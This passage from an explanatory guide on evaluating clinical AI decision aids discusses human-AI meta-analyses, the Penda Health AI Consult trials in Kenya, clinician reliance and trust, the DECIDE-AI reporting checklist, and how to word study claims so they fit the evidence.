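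Time per case can differ too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model spent almost nine minutes (519 seconds) on each written case. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a median consultation time of 11 minutes in Kenyan clinics. Clinicians there have to question and examine the patient in that time, as well as consider any advice.

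| Problem | Sign in a report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Willing participants | No count of people invited, or most participants know the developers | Invite a whole department and report how many declined |
| Wish to please | The developers ran the interviews and heard almost no criticism | Use an independent interviewer and present both tools as equals |
| Novelty | The researchers introduced only the aid as new | Call the tools A and B, and repeat the ratings after several weeks |
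| Being watched | Experts check more evidence in the session than in their normal work | Leave the room, and compare the session with logs from ordinary shifts |
| No consequences | Old or invented cases, and nobody reviews the decisions | Have experts defend some decisions to a senior colleague, then test live use under supervision |
| Unusual time per case | No comparison with the time available at work | Time real cases first, then set the same limit and include interruptions |

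### What larger studies have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of other studies. It covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

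The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and has similar results, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The estimate of the loss is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

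In the AICare figures, too, clinicians were more accurate with the aid than without it, but less accurate than the aid alone. The larger body of evidence makes this pattern more believable than the small study could by itself.

These averages are of little use for predicting how a particular aid will perform, because results varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI. For example, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Specialists who outperform their aid may therefore use it better than experiments with lay people suggest.

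The 2026 analysis partly supports this idea, because crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. It also found larger gains over people working alone in studies that included explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations or participant type. However, studies that include explanations may differ from others in many ways. The results also suggest that smaller studies report larger benefits, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished.

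Most of this evidence comes from experiments rather than daily work, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the set-ups researchers choose may not represent practical use. Lai and colleagues list experiments with fictional tasks, such as recommending medicines for aliens, and caution that the results may not carry over to real applications.

Trials with professionals have produced mixed results. In the 2024 trial with written cases, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training scored far higher with a model than without one. The first trial was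 therefore not enough to conclude that language models do not help physicians. Because the trials differed in both training and tasks, they do not show which difference mattered.

Specialists have also benefited in some tests. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, which covered 91 prescribing errors in 16 specialties, a pharmacist working with a model was more accurate (61%) than either alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of a model's responses, but assessments made by a cardiologist and the model together contained fewer errors overall.

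### From a small audit to a large trial in Kenya

It is hard to find an aid that researchers tested first on a small scale and then in a large trial. The best example here is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool uses a language model to review the patient's record and warn of possible mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship.

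Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an early safety audit in which Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, though one case had too little information to judge. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a later review of 1,469 records from what appears to be the same tool. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes.

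The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of cases had contained harmful advice by the audit team's standards, only about one in 3,000 audits of 99 cases would have found none. The audit team may have judged the advice more leniently than the panel did, or the tool may have changed. If the team was too lenient, auditing more cases would not have fixed the problem, though using outside reviewers might have.

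Two larger studies then compared clinicians with and without a redesigned version of the tool.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Patients | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment | 13% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
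| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool |

Every clinician who answered the survey in the 2025 study said the tool had improved the quality of their care. The ratings of diagnosis and treatment support their view, but neither study found a significant difference in patients' health. In the 2026 trial, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for clinic and clinician, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

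In both studies, physicians rated the care from written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve, so some of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better decisions. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis. The 2026 trial began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some clinicians without the tool may already have learned from it.

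### How reliance changes at work

Researchers who observe an aid in daily use can find problems that a test session would miss. When many Penda clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to give advice in time, and the team noticed this only by watching clinicians at work. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Others had already explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. In a test session with old records, a doctor can easily change a prescription because no patient is waiting for it.

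Reliance also changed over time. Clinicians had to read a warning when the tool gave a red alert, but could then ignore it. Korom and colleagues measured how often clinicians resolved these warnings by counting visits that ended with a red alert still in place. They ran the tool silently for the comparison group to count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those without it.

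Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their figures compared with their peers'. The number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. A one-hour study in the first month would have missed this change, and a study after the coaching would have measured the effects of both the managers' attention and the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the start also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that don't trigger red alerts.

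The 2026 trial offered clinicians no incentives to follow the tool. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert recommendations to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of the recommendations fully and 57.3% partly. All the clinicians surveyed in the earlier study had praised the tool, which is another reason not to assume that clinicians who approve of a tool will rely on it.

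### Trust in the hospital behind the aid

At work, clinicians also consider who has approved an aid and who will be blamed if it is wrong. Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions in Jordan between November 2025 and February 2026. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that an aid works "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist pointed out that antibiotic resistance differs between Jordan and the United States, so advice based on American data could be dangerous.

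Others relied on their institution's judgement. An oncology nurse said, "I would trust it if the hospital says it is verified and safe," and added that she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. If a nurse like her rates an aid highly in a study at a hospital that has approved it, her score partly reflects trust in the hospital. Nurses at other hospitals may rate the same aid lower.

Several participants worried about legal responsibility. The cardiologist expected to face questions if he overruled an aid that turned out to be right, and to take the blame if he followed one that was wrong. A study with old records cannot reproduce this dilemma, but researchers can at least ask participants who they think would be responsible for a mistake and whether their trust depends on the hospital's approval.

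The interviews are limited evidence about daily use because some participants were imagining future tools rather than describing ones they had used. Translation or editing may also have removed part of what participants said. The analysis refers to the cardiologist's "metaphor of professional probation", but the printed quotation contains no such metaphor.

### What the DECIDE-AI guideline asks for

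Readers can judge whether findings apply to their own hospital only if researchers describe the setting properly. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers small, early studies in which an aid influences the care of real patients. The AICare study used old records, so it falls outside this scope, but most of the checklist would still be useful for it.

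The checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should state the version of the aid, how they recruited and trained its users, and how often people used it. They should report how often users agreed with the aid, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred and how performance changed with experience. If the developers altered the aid during the study, researchers should report when and why.

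Trust is not on the checklist. The experts agreed that it influences decisions, but found no accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. They also made comparison groups optional, because early studies are usually too small to show whether an aid works better than ordinary care. A study meant to find faults can do without a comparison group, but one that claims an improvement needs it. Some experts suggested reporting usability tests separately, since developers often carry them out before clinical use. Usability stayed on the checklist because such tests cannot reveal every problem that arises with real patients, as Penda's slow alerts show.

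Researchers often leave out AI-specific details. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies of AI decision aids for glaucoma against a reporting guideline. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of its general items but only 30.3% of its AI-specific ones. Ten of the 19 had appeared by May 2022, when the guideline was published, so they could hardly have followed it. Complete reporting also does not make a study sound, because a report can fully describe a biased recruitment method.

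### When ratings, decisions and comments disagree

Researchers should not average conflicting results or pick the most flattering one. Suppose the invented study of 12 experts produced the following evidence.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust scale | 10 of 12 experts scored above 5 out of 7 |
| Decisions | Experts accepted wrong advice in 14 of 24 cases |
| Interviews | 9 of 12 experts said they check the aid's reasons |
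| Screen log | Experts opened the evidence behind the reason in 5 of the 14 cases in which they accepted wrong advice |

The experts' description of how they check predictions does not match the nine cases in which they accepted wrong advice without opening the evidence. They may check only when a prediction surprises them, or they may have told the interviewer what they thought a careful doctor should say. In the other five cases, they looked at the evidence and still missed the error. The developers could help with the first nine cases by putting the evidence next to the prediction, but the other five require better training or a clearer warning.

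To find such patterns, researchers can add comments to a table of each expert's trust score and decisions, like the earlier one for experts A, B and C. They should also check that the results cover the same period and patients, because a trust rating at the end of a session covers all ten cases, while a comment may be about one memorable mistake. If the results still conflict, researchers should report this and use the comments to suggest why the ratings and decisions differ.

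### Wording claims to fit the evidence

"Clinicians trust the system" is in the present tense and doesn't specify a group, so it seems to apply to all clinicians at all times. A better sentence would include who took part, what they did and under what conditions. The three examples below use, in order, the figures from Zhu and colleagues, the invented study and the 2026 Kenyan trial.

| Claim that goes too far | Claim that the data support |
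|---|---|
| "Clinicians trust the system." | "After one session with old records, 16 clinicians at two Chinese hospitals rated their trust in AICare at 5.2 out of 7 on average. We recruited them through professional contacts." |
| "Experts know when to reject the aid's advice." | "When the aid was wrong and the experts had first been right, they kept their answer in 10 of 16 decisions. All 16 decisions concerned the same two patients." |
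| "The tool improves patient care." | "Reviewers rated the notes of clinicians with the tool more highly. We found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days." |

The longer sentences belong in the abstract as well as the results section. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy an aid may read only the abstract, and would otherwise miss that the participants knew the developers or that the aid made only two mistakes.
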